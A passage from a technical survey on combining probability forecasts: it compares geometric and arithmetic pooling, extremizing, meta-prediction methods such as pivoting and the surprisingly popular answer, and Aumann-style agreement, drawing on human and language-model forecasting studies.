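A few dozen resolved questions are too few to show how far to extremize an average, but larger records are enough to compare pooling rules. On forecasts by people, the geometric mean of the odds has usually outperformed the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, and extremizing has often improved it further. On forecasts by language models, the results are mixed.

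### Forecasts by people

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared pooling rules using Good Judgment Project forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of the odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, and an extremized version did better still. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a summary of this work, the best extremizing factor was between 1.16 and 3.92. Factors in that range turn an average of 70% into anything from 73% to 97%. The researchers fitted the factor to these same forecasts, so hindsight may explain part of its advantage.

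Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, provides a larger set of questions. The table gives scores for 899 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by 2021, most of which had between 30 and 190 forecasters. In the last two columns, people who had updated their forecasts recently get more weight.

| Method | Brier score, equal weights | Log score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted | Log score, recent forecasts weighted |
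|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized from 50% | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from 50% | 0.126 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from 36% | 0.120 | 0.377 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

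The geometric mean beats the arithmetic mean by 0.006 to 0.008 in Brier score. Giving recent forecasts more weight improves the score by about twice as much, so out-of-date forecasts reduce accuracy more than using the arithmetic mean does.

Most of the geometric mean's lead disappears once both averages are extremized. With equal weights, the gap in Brier score shrinks from 0.008 to 0.001. The geometric mean of the odds is usually further from 50% than the arithmetic mean, and the Metaculus crowd was underconfident in its early years, so any method that gave bolder forecasts had an advantage. The extremizing factors in those two rows, between 1.5 and 1.6, worked best on these same questions.

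The last row uses Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, about 1.7 for groups this large, to push the pooled forecast away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved yes. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, pushing away from 50% by the same factor scores 0.111, so starting from 36% improves the score by 0.005. This supports Lichtendahl and colleagues' argument for starting from the base rate, although nobody could have known the exact rate in advance.

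These scores came without standard errors, but we can estimate whether chance explains the gap between the scores of the two plain averages. If the averages differ by d on a question, their squared errors differ by at most 2d. If they typically differed by five percentage points, the standard error of the score gap over 899 independent questions would be at most 0.0033. The observed gap of 0.006 to 0.008 is roughly twice that, so it is probably not due to chance, though the margin isn't wide. Many of the questions concerned related events, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker.

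Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, found a much larger improvement by first correcting each person's forecasts for over- or underconfidence and then averaging the log odds. This method lowered the Brier score by 26.7% compared with simple averaging and gave a better forecast on 86% of the problems.

The median has also done fairly well against the arithmetic mean. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the two on the first thirty forecasts for each question in human forecasting tournaments, and the median generally did better because outliers affect it less.

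### Forecasts by language models

Differences between simple pools of language-model forecasts are often too small to matter. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled ten forecasts per question from its own system and got Brier scores of 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1138 with the median and 0.1142 with a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports Brier scores of 0.194 for the geometric mean of the odds and 0.197 for the median, and two standard errors is about 0.024 for each score. We can't judge the uncertainty of the difference from these standard errors, because they apply to each score separately and both pools used the same questions.

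The arithmetic mean won clearly in one test. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) asked 15 models, without internet search, about 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. The arithmetic mean scored 0.313, better than the median's 0.343, and the geometric mean of the odds did worse than both. But answering 50% every time would have scored better still, at 0.250. The models were badly overconfident on these questions, so the best simple pool was the one that stayed closest to 50%.

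Douven also used 160 older questions to train two methods of combining the models' forecasts. Logistic regression scored 0.241 and a small neural network 0.264, so only the regression beat a constant forecast of 50%. The regression gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of those nine lowered the combined forecast.

In a larger test, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, took 16 groups of models from ForecastBench and asked how often two weaker models could together match the best one in their group. They tried 1,121 pairs:

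| Method | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Pairs within 5% of its Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.2% | 30.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 33.5% |
| Weighted sum of log odds, learned weights | 7.5% | 41.7% |
| Weighted sum of probabilities, learned weights | 28.1% | 65.1% |

Neither plain average has a clear advantage. The learned sum of probabilities does much better, probably in part because its weights don't have to add up to 1. With weights of 0.4 each, it turns two forecasts of 50% into 40%, whereas a weighted sum of log odds leaves them at 50% whatever the weights. The sum of probabilities can therefore correct models whose forecasts are biased towards yes. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) found that bias in an earlier set of twelve models, whose average forecast was well above 50% although yes and no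 outcomes were almost equally common.

Extremizing helped in the tests in *AIA Forecaster*, but when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log odds of a set of averaged model forecasts by √3 (about 1.73), the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts also became less consistent. For example, if a model gives a claim 70% and its negation 40%, the two probabilities add up to 110%, and multiplying their log odds by √3 raises the total to 114%.

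### How the score affects the comparison

The Brier score and the log score penalize confident mistakes very differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.980 and the log score is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.01%, the Brier score is barely worse, at 0.9998, but the log score doubles to 9.2.

The choice of scoring rule can change which pool scores better. On 847 of the Metaculus questions, extremizing the geometric mean by a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386. The stronger adjustment made most forecasts a little better but greatly increased the penalty for a few mistakes.

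Both scores are proper, which means a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that every proper score has a matching pooling rule, which is the arithmetic mean for the Brier score and the geometric mean for the log score.

A hypothetical contractor hires two experts, pays each according to their score, and earns money according to the score of her own forecast. Her profit is her score minus the average of the experts' scores. If the experts say 10% and 50%, the arithmetic mean of their forecasts is 30%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 25%.

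| Her forecast | Brier improvement if the event happens | Brier improvement if it doesn't | Log improvement if it happens | Log improvement if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.043 |
| 25% | −0.033 | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Under the Brier score, 30% guarantees an improvement of 0.040, the variance of the two forecasts. Any other number does worse in one of the two outcomes. Under the log score, 25% guarantees the largest improvement.

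The result doesn't show which pool will score better on real questions. On Metaculus, the geometric mean did better on both scores. The contractor's guarantee compares her only with the average expert. Neither that guarantee nor Elkin and Pettigrew's argument from expected accuracy accounts for whether the experts' evidence is independent.

### The case for averaging probabilities

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the most detailed case against the geometric mean. Its first argument is that the method can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives a different one 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log odds separately for each event gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.5% instead of 100%. One reply suggests rescaling each figure to a third. The author objects that the probability of A then depends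 on whether anyone asked about B and C, as in the earlier rain example. Here, though, the change is less than one percentage point.

The essay also argues that an extreme probability need not come from strong evidence. Suppose one expert gives every possible sequence of 20 coin flips the same chance, about one in a million, and another gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert claims to know something unusual about the coin, although the first expert's probability is much closer to zero. Again, the strength of the evidence shows in how far each expert has moved from the starting point, which for a single sequence is far below 50%.

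The essay also argues that expected losses are proportional to probability, so decisions should depend on an average of probabilities. The premise is true, but it concerns how to use a probability once we have it, not how to combine the evidence behind several probabilities.

A commenter replied with a simulation in which the probability of an event changes as news arrives, and each forecaster checks it once, at a random time. Whoever checked last knows everything the others know, but nobody knows who that was. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities, especially when the news was more dramatic. As in the earlier example with two jars of marbles, the better-informed forecasters tend to be more extreme, and averaging log odds gives them more influence.

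Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in 20 million. Another reply applied the same numbers to the question of whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, where the tenth person has looked up the sequence and found it in every variant of the COVID-19 virus. In that case one in ten is the best answer and both averages are too low, but we can't distinguish it from the lottery case using the numbers alone.

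Averaging log odds is sometimes correct, although the essay claims it never is. We have already seen that it is right when people make random errors in reading the same evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) adds a less obvious case, in which two forecasters have independent evidence but both exaggerate it. Suppose each starts at 50%, has evidence worth 4 to 1, and reports 16 to 1, doubling the log odds. Averaging their log odds gives 16 to 1, which is what the two pieces of evidence support together.

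### Very low forecasts and zeros

Suppose nine forecasters say 10% and a tenth says something lower:

| Tenth forecast | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean, extremized from 50% by 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 9.0% | 10% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| 0% | 9.0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The forecaster at 0.01% nearly halves the geometric mean, while the arithmetic mean is almost the same as if she had said 0%. In a group of 100, with the other 99 at 10%, she would lower the geometric mean only to 9.4%, but a single forecast of 0% would still make it 0%.

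Software needs a rule for forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. Peng and colleagues return 0% if any model's forecast is 0% and none is 100%, and return 50% if there are forecasts of both 0% and 100%. Under the log score, a pooled forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, and that one question then determines the result of the whole comparison.

A common alternative is to replace zeros with a small positive number, but the geometric mean then depends on the number chosen. In the example above, replacing the zero with 1% gives a geometric mean of 8.0%, 0.1% gives 6.5%, and one in a million gives 3.4%. If nobody can ask the forecaster for a revised figure, the replacement should be no lower than the smallest probability she could plausibly justify.

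The test also needs a rule for missing forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) runs a model five times and enters 50% for any run that fails. If the other four runs return 95%, one failure lowers the pooled forecast by 9 percentage points under the arithmetic mean and by about 4 under the geometric mean of odds. Leaving out the failed run would keep both at 95%.

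### What the comparisons leave open

A test averages over questions on which the forecasters shared different amounts of evidence. Suppose the two forecasters who start at 50% and always report 80% or 20% have the same evidence on half the questions and independent evidence on the other half. When both say 80%, the event happens 80% of the time if their evidence is the same and 94% of the time if it is independent. Over all the questions where both say 80%, it happens 86% of the time, so the factor that scores best in the test would turn 80% into 86%, which is too high when the evidence is the same and too low when it is independent.

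The best factor also reflects the combined effects of shared evidence and overconfidence. A factor of 1 could mean that forecasters all have the same evidence, or that they have independent evidence and exaggerate it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) address part of this problem. They apply many pools to geopolitical forecasts and use their model of bias, information and noise to separate the ways each pool improves accuracy.

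A factor tuned on one group may not work on another, or even on the same group later. By Metaculus's own measure, its crowd went from 22% underconfident before 2020 to 4% afterwards. On about 200 later questions, a factor repeatedly refitted to the latest 100 results did almost no better than the plain geometric mean.

The comparisons are least informative about very rare events. The Metaculus forecasts were limited to between 1% and 99%, so nobody could have forecast 0.01%. Even without such limits, a test would need many resolved questions. Suppose events have a true chance of 1%, and one pool gives 1% while another gives 0.1%. The expected difference in Brier score would reach two standard errors only after about 2,000 independent questions had resolved, or about 1,100 with the log score.

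### Testing a rule on one's own forecasts

Before looking at any results, a group should write down which pooling rules it will compare, which score it will use, and how it will treat zeros and missing forecasts. Someone who tries twenty rules and reports the best one will usually find one that scores impressively well by luck. All the forecasts for a question should come from about the same date. Otherwise, a rule may score better mainly because it gives less weight to old forecasts.

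The group should then fit any weights or factors on earlier questions and test them on later ones. Related questions should all go in the same set. In their main test, Peng and colleagues randomly split the parts of multi-part questions between the two sets, so the answer to one part could help fit the weights used on another. They kept the parts together in their separate tests on politics and finance. For language models, the test questions should also resolve after the training data ends. The models in Douven's study were more accurate on questions that had resolved before that point, some by 26 percentage points.

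The comparison should use the difference between the two pools' scores on each question. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. For example, two pools might average 0.150 and 0.154 on 400 questions. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, each average has a standard error of 0.01 and the pools look the same. But if the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.03, the mean difference has a standard error of 0.0015, and the gap of 0.004 is more than twice that.

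Counting how many questions each pool wins also helps. Douven's logistic regression lowered the Brier score by 23% compared with the arithmetic mean but beat it on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them. The neural network lowered the score by only 16% but beat the mean on 62 questions. The comparison should also include a constant forecast at the base rate of the earlier questions, since a pool can beat all its rivals and still do worse than that forecast.

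If twenty of the questions depend on the same election, they aren't twenty independent tests. The group can allow for this by repeatedly redrawing whole clusters of related questions at random, with replacement, and recalculating the difference each time. If the middle 95% of the results includes zero, the data don't show which pool is better.

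## Asking forecasters what the others will say

Even without a record of resolved questions, a group can learn something about its shared evidence by asking each forecaster for a probability and a meta-prediction, which is a guess at the average probability the others will give. People base this guess mainly on evidence they think the others also have. If the actual average is higher than the group predicted, the group's private evidence probably favours the claim more than its shared evidence does.

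In the earlier example of a coin with unknown bias, two people each see a toss land heads and say 2/3 for the next toss. If they know they saw the same toss, each predicts that the other will say 2/3. If they know they saw separate tosses, each thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other saw heads and will say 2/3, and a 1/3 chance that the other saw tails and will say 1/3. Each person's meta-prediction is then the weighted average, 5/9. The right combined forecast is 2/3 in the first case and 3/4 in the second, and someone combining the forecasts can tell the cases apart only from the meta-predictions.

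### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, use the gap between the two averages to correct the group's estimate, a method they call pivoting. In their model, people estimate an unknown rate, such as a coin's chance of heads. The prior and the evidence that everyone has would together support an estimate of s. Forecaster i has also seen a private sample of cases with an average of tᵢ. If the private sample makes up a fraction w of all the evidence the forecaster has, the forecaster's estimate is

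xᵢ = (1 − w)s + wtᵢ

To predict another person's estimate, the forecaster has to guess the average of that person's private sample. The best guess is the forecaster's own estimate of the rate, xᵢ, so the meta-prediction is

zᵢ = (1 − w)s + wxᵢ

Averaging each equation over the group and subtracting one from the other gives

average estimate − average meta-prediction = w × (average of the private samples − average estimate)

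In a large group, the private samples contain so many cases that their average is very close to the true rate. Solving for it gives the pivot:

corrected estimate = average estimate + (1/w) × (average estimate − average meta-prediction)

The person combining the estimates usually doesn't know w, but it can't be more than 1, so the gap should be multiplied by at least 1. Palley and Soll's minimal pivot multiplies it by 1. If the mean estimate is 60% and the mean meta-prediction is 55%, the minimal pivot adds the 5-point gap to the mean estimate and gives 65%. The correct figure would be 70% if half of each person's evidence is private, and 80% if only a quarter is.

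Pivoting can also work when the evidence concerns a single event. Suppose a large group starts at 50% on a claim that is in fact false. Everyone reads the same misleading report, which favours the claim 4 to 1, and then runs an independent test that is right 80% of the time. Four fifths get a negative result and return to 50%, while the rest get a positive result and move to 94%. Their average is 59%, so extremizing from 50% would make it worse. But their average meta-prediction is 74%, because the report made them expect more positive tests than they got. The minimal pivot subtracts the gap between these two averages from the group's average, lowering it to about 43%. Subtracting twice the gap gives 28%, and subtracting 3.8 times the gap gives the correct answer of 0%.

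### How far to pivot

Some members of a group may have no private evidence. If a share p of the group has some, and everyone knows p, then in a large group the gap between the two averages is a fraction pw of the distance from the average estimate to the truth, so the right multiplier is 1/(pw). If half the group has private evidence, and that evidence makes up half of what those people know, the minimal pivot covers only a quarter of the distance to the truth.

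*Neutral Pivoting* recommends a multiplier of 2. Since pw is never more than 1, doubling the gap can overshoot the truth by at most as much as the plain average missed it. In a large group that fits the model, a multiplier of 2 is therefore never worse than averaging, but any larger multiplier could be. A multiplier of 2 had a lower error than the mean in all twelve sets of experimental data. The best multiplier in hindsight ranged from about 1.5 to 7.8, and was above 2 in nine of the twelve.

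In small groups, even the minimal pivot can go too far, because a few private samples don't outweigh the shared evidence. For n forecasters who all have equally much private evidence, Palley and Soll's model implies a multiplier of

(n − 1) ÷ (1 + (n − 1)w)

For the two people who saw separate tosses, w is 1/3, because the uniform prior counts as two observed tosses. The right multiplier for the gap is 0.75, which moves their average from 67% to the correct 75%. The minimal pivot gives 78%, and doubling the gap gives 89%. Pivoting also magnifies random errors in the two averages, and *Neutral Pivoting* finds that its method performs poorly with groups of about five.

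Pivoting also helped less with very biased coins in Palley and Soll's experiments. The minimal pivot helped most when the true chance of heads was near 50%, and least when it was near 0% or 100%. Participants' estimates and meta-predictions both drifted towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair.

A pivot can produce an impossible probability. For example, an average forecast of 95% with an average meta-prediction of 85% becomes 105%. *Neutral Pivoting* cuts such figures off at 100%, but the log score gives a 100% forecast an infinite penalty if the event doesn't happen.

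### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, apply a similar idea to votes. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and most said yes. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is a large and famous city. People who voted yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who voted no expected to be in the minority, so "no" got more votes than the group predicted. Prelec and colleagues call this the surprisingly popular answer and choose it over the majority's.

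To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would vote yes if it weren't. If voters know these rates but not the right answer, they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual figure is 60%, so "yes" gets a smaller share than predicted and "no" gets a larger one. The argument only requires that more people vote for an answer when it is true than when it is false.

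People's votes and confidence aren't enough to find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Prelec and colleagues show this with two imaginary questions, one modelled on Philadelphia and the other on Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' probability for yes | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' probability for yes | 17% | 17% |
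| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are the same for each question, so any formula that uses only votes and probabilities must give the same answer to both questions. The questions differ in the common prior and in how people would vote if the other answer were true, and the predictions reflect both differences.

In tests on 490 questions, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority's. On the 290 questions where people also rated their confidence, it produced 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than weighting votes by confidence. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a fairly even split, which left little room for the surprisingly popular answer to differ from the majority's.

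The questions also included prices of artworks. Since expensive works are rare, people tend to guess low when they don't recognize one. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

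The evidence from predictions of real events is weaker. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* found that the method's predictions largely overlapped with those from majority and confidence-weighted votes. The method did worse than both among 32 people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, but slightly better among those with perfect scores on a knowledge test.

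### Weighting people by their meta-predictions

The surprisingly popular method chooses an answer but doesn't give a probability. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) gets one by taking a weighted average of people's forecasts. Each person's weight is proportional to the difference between their own forecast and the average they expect from the others. Suppose two people say 60% and expect the others to average 58%, while a third says 20% and expects the others to average 50%. The third person gets 88% of the weight, and the pooled forecast is 25%, compared with a simple average of 47%.

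In Palley and Soll's model, this difference is proportional to how far private evidence has moved a person's estimate from the shared one. People with better evidence tend to move further and so get more weight. But someone whose extensive private evidence confirms the shared estimate gets no weight.

Martinie and colleagues tested the method on 500 true-or-false school science statements with 459 participants, who each judged 100 of them. They extremized the result away from 50% by a factor of 2.5, which they had chosen in advance. The method's Brier score was 0.062 better than that of a simple average and 0.034 better than that of the minimal pivot, both extremized in the same way. These gains are large compared with the differences between ordinary averages on Metaculus, but some people know the answer to a school science question. The method showed no significant advantage on forecasts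 of college basketball games, where the group didn't seem to include any experts.

In *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) developed a version of the surprisingly popular method that uses people's confidence. It outperformed the original on 500 questions. People who were right more often on similar questions had more influence on its answers.

Two other methods use the meta-predictions differently. One is knowledge weighting, which Palley and Satopää (2023) introduced in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*. It chooses weights that bring the weighted average of the meta-predictions as close as possible to the group's actual average. The idea is that a weighted group that predicts the others' estimates well should also estimate the quantity itself well.

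Peker (2022) proposes the surprising overshoot method in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*. In Palley and Soll's model, when the group is large, a person's meta-prediction is above the average estimate exactly when their own estimate is above the true rate. So if 30% of the meta-predictions are above the average estimate, the method picks an estimate that 30% of the group's estimates exceed. Because it always picks an existing estimate, it can't give a probability below 0% or above 100%.

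*Neutral Pivoting* compares these two methods with the mean and with pivoting. The table shows some of its results as root mean squared errors (the square root of the average squared error), in calories for the first row and percentage points for the rest.

| Task | Questions | Mean | Minimal pivot | Doubled pivot | Knowledge weighting | Surprising overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 36 | 419 | 399 | 382 | 394 | 403 |
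| Coins, everyone has private tosses | 72 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some people have private tosses | 24 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Coins, experts all see the same extra tosses | 24 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 96 | 43.4 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 42.8 |
| Easiest science statements | 100 | 31.9 | 27.4 | 23.8 | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| Hardest science statements | 100 | 46.0 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 43.1 | 44.0 |

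The choice between the four methods usually matters less than asking for meta-predictions at all. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) likewise describes recent improvements as mild. Peker finds that surprising overshoot works best with more than about 30 people who disagree strongly, and suggests a simple average or the minimal pivot for very small groups. All the methods gained little on basketball, the only real forecasting task in the table. When the experts all saw the same extra tosses, none of the four methods was significantly better than the mean, because the experts shared only one extra sample.

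### How many questions are enough

Asking a forecaster to predict another's estimate can sometimes solve the whole problem. In the earlier example from Frongillo and colleagues, each forecaster sees one shared quantity and one private quantity, then estimates the sum of all the quantities. Suppose the shared quantity is 5 and the private ones are 1, −2 and 4, so the estimates are 6, 3 and 9. Each quantity is zero on average, so the first forecaster, who can't see the second's private quantity, predicts that the second will say 5. This prediction equals the shared quantity, so subtracting it from each estimate gives the private quantities, and adding all four quantities gives the correct total of 8.

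More complicated overlaps require more questions. Frongillo and colleagues prove that when any subset of n forecasters can share evidence, n well-chosen questions, one for each forecaster, are always enough to recover the best estimate. With only d questions, the best method can guarantee only a fraction d/n of the possible improvement over the prior. For example, ten questions for 40 forecasters would guarantee a quarter of it.

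The questions can be very hard to answer, though. A forecaster might have to say what she expects a colleague to expect a third person to say, and so on. If each question can involve only a limited number of people, the methods that Frongillo and colleagues study guarantee good results only when that limit is well above the square root of the number of forecasters. With 100 forecasters, each might have to reason about many more than ten people at once.

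Chen and colleagues' list of recent work that uses beliefs about others' answers includes a 2025 paper by Ai and others that pools answers from language models. Models can also be bad at predicting what other models will answer. If several models make the same mistake and predict that the rest will make it too, their predictions about the others match their own answers and don't reveal the mistake.

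### When meta-predictions mislead

People tend to assume that others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, point out that this can be reasonable, because a person's own answer is some evidence of what others think. Palley and Soll's model also includes this effect, since each meta-prediction depends partly on the person's own estimate. But people may rely too much or too little on their own opinions when predicting those of others.

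Suppose the shared evidence supports 50%, the true figure is 70%, and half of each person's evidence is private. The average estimate is 60%. If people predict the others' estimates correctly, their average prediction is 55%, which is 5 points below the average estimate. Adding twice that gap to the average estimate gives 70%. If people rely too heavily on their own opinions and predict 58%, the same method gives only 64%. If they ignore their own evidence and predict 50%, it gives 80%. People's overreliance on their own opinions may be one reason such large multipliers would have worked best in some of the experiments.

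Forecasters can also be wrong about who knows what. Ten people might read the same report and all say 30%, while each wrongly believes that the others haven't read it and will say 50%. The minimal pivot gives 10%, although the group has no private evidence and the right figure is 30%. If specialists make the opposite mistake and think everyone knows what they know, they predict that the others will agree with them. This shrinks the gap between their own forecasts and the forecasts they expect from others, which hides their private evidence.

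Some people find the second question too hard and answer 50%. Prelec and colleagues note that for votes this only moves the result closer to the majority's answer. These 50% answers can do more harm to a pivot. If everyone answers 50%, the minimal pivot extremizes the average from 50% with a factor of 2. In the earlier example of the false claim and the misleading report, this would raise the average from 59% to 68% instead of lowering it to 43%.

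Forecasters can also manipulate the result. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict that few others will choose it, which makes its actual vote count look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that rewards people for predicting the votes accurately and for giving answers that are more common than the group predicted.

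This system doesn't require the correct answer, so it also works for questions that will never resolve, such as what would have happened under a different policy. But without a resolution, nobody can check whether a gap came from private evidence or from a mistake about the other forecasters. Even a perfect method can only give the answer that the group's evidence supports. Prelec and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether an event is more likely than not given current evidence, instead of whether it will happen.

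### Mistaking a predicted share for a probability

A forecast of what others will say is easy to misreport as a forecast of the event. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who regularly answer questions about AI. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average estimates were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress.

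The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities that experts gave to each scenario. Critics objected that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, and the institute corrected its wording. In the revised report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress.

Two panelists could both answer 23% when asked what share of the panel will choose rapid progress, even if they hold very different beliefs about how the panel will answer. One might be certain that exactly 23% will choose it. The other might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will.

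The second panelist could also reasonably answer 0%, since that is the most likely share. An average share matches a probability only if panelists report the share they expect on average and the probability is that a randomly chosen panelist will pick the scenario.

One of the report's authors defended the question because it lets the institute reward accurate answers about scenarios that are otherwise hard to judge. But the panelists didn't give their own probabilities for the scenarios, so there is nothing to compare the predicted shares with, and pivoting can't correct them.

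## Exchanging probabilities repeatedly until they agree

Forecasters can also tell one another their probabilities, revise them, and repeat. If they start from a common prior and reason perfectly, they will end up agreeing, even if nobody mentions their evidence. The probability they agree on may still differ from the one their combined evidence supports.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have a common prior and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Aumann notes that if two people tell each other their credences and trust each other, the credences become common knowledge.

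Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 4. The claim is true in states 1 and 4. Ann learns whether the state is among the first two or the last two, and Bob learns only whether it is state 4. If the state is 1, Ann's credence is 50% and Bob's is 33%, and each knows the other's.

Each can work out the other's credence. Ann is at 50% whatever she learns, and Bob is at 33% in both states Ann considers possible. But Bob can't rule out state 3, where Ann would think the state might be 4 and Bob might therefore be at 100%. So Bob can't be sure that Ann knows his credence. His credence therefore isn't common knowledge, and the two can go on disagreeing.

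The proof uses the smallest set of states that both people commonly know to contain the true one. This set consists of whole groups of states that Ann can't tell apart. If her credence is commonly known to be q, it must be q in each of these groups, so the claim has probability q over the whole set. If Bob's credence is commonly known to be r, the same argument shows that the claim has probability r over the set. With a common prior, the claim has only one probability over that set, so q equals r.

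### What each announcement rules out

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, describe how two people can get to that point. They take turns announcing their current credences, and after each announcement the listener rules out the states in which the speaker would have said something else. In Aumann's example, with state 1 as the true state, the conversation goes like this:

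| Speaker | Announcement | What it rules out | States still possible to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | Nothing, because she would say this in every state | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bob | 33% | State 4, where he would say 100% | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ann | 50% | State 3, where she would now say 0% | 1, 2 |
| Bob | 50% | Nothing | 1, 2 |

Bob learns nothing when Ann first says 50%, but when she says it again after hearing his 33%, he can rule out state 3. If the state had been 3, she would have worked that out from his answer and dropped to 0%.

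The process has to end if there are finitely many states, because every informative announcement lets someone distinguish states that they couldn't distinguish before, and this can happen only finitely many times. But for any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which the two people repeat the same conflicting credences for n − 1 steps and then agree.

An early agreement can also break down. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), the same two economists construct a conversation in which both people say 25% twice and then both move to 75%. Each repetition of 25% rules out states in which the speaker would have become certain. They prove that any finite sequence of announcements could come from two perfect reasoners, unless someone says 0% or 100% and the other person doesn't immediately agree. An outsider therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether the speakers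 reasoned well.

### Agreement without the combined evidence

A listener who knows what a speaker might have seen can infer evidence from the speaker's probability. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example with a coin that is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads.

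When Abigail says 90%, Benjamin learns that she saw heads. If she saw the same flip as he did, he should stay at 90%, and if she saw the other one, he should move to 99%. He can't tell which, so he says 94%. Abigail then moves to 94% too, and they stay there. They have each learned that the other saw heads, but not whether they saw the same flip. They could have found out by saying which flip they saw.

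The exchange can also fail completely, as with the two forecasters described earlier, who always say 50% but together know the answer. Suppose Ann and Bob each privately flip a fair coin, and the claim is that the coins match. Each says 50% whatever their own coin shows, so they agree at once and neither learns anything. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus.

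Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that, for almost every choice of prior probabilities, the first exchange avoids such failures and reaches the probability that the combined evidence supports. For example, if each coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ann says 51% after heads and 49% after tails. Bob can then infer her result and announce the answer.

This helps little in practice, because Bob has to know the exact bias and Ann has to report her credence to the nearest percentage point. If she rounds it to the nearest 5%, she says 50% either way and they return to a false consensus.

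### When agreement is accurate

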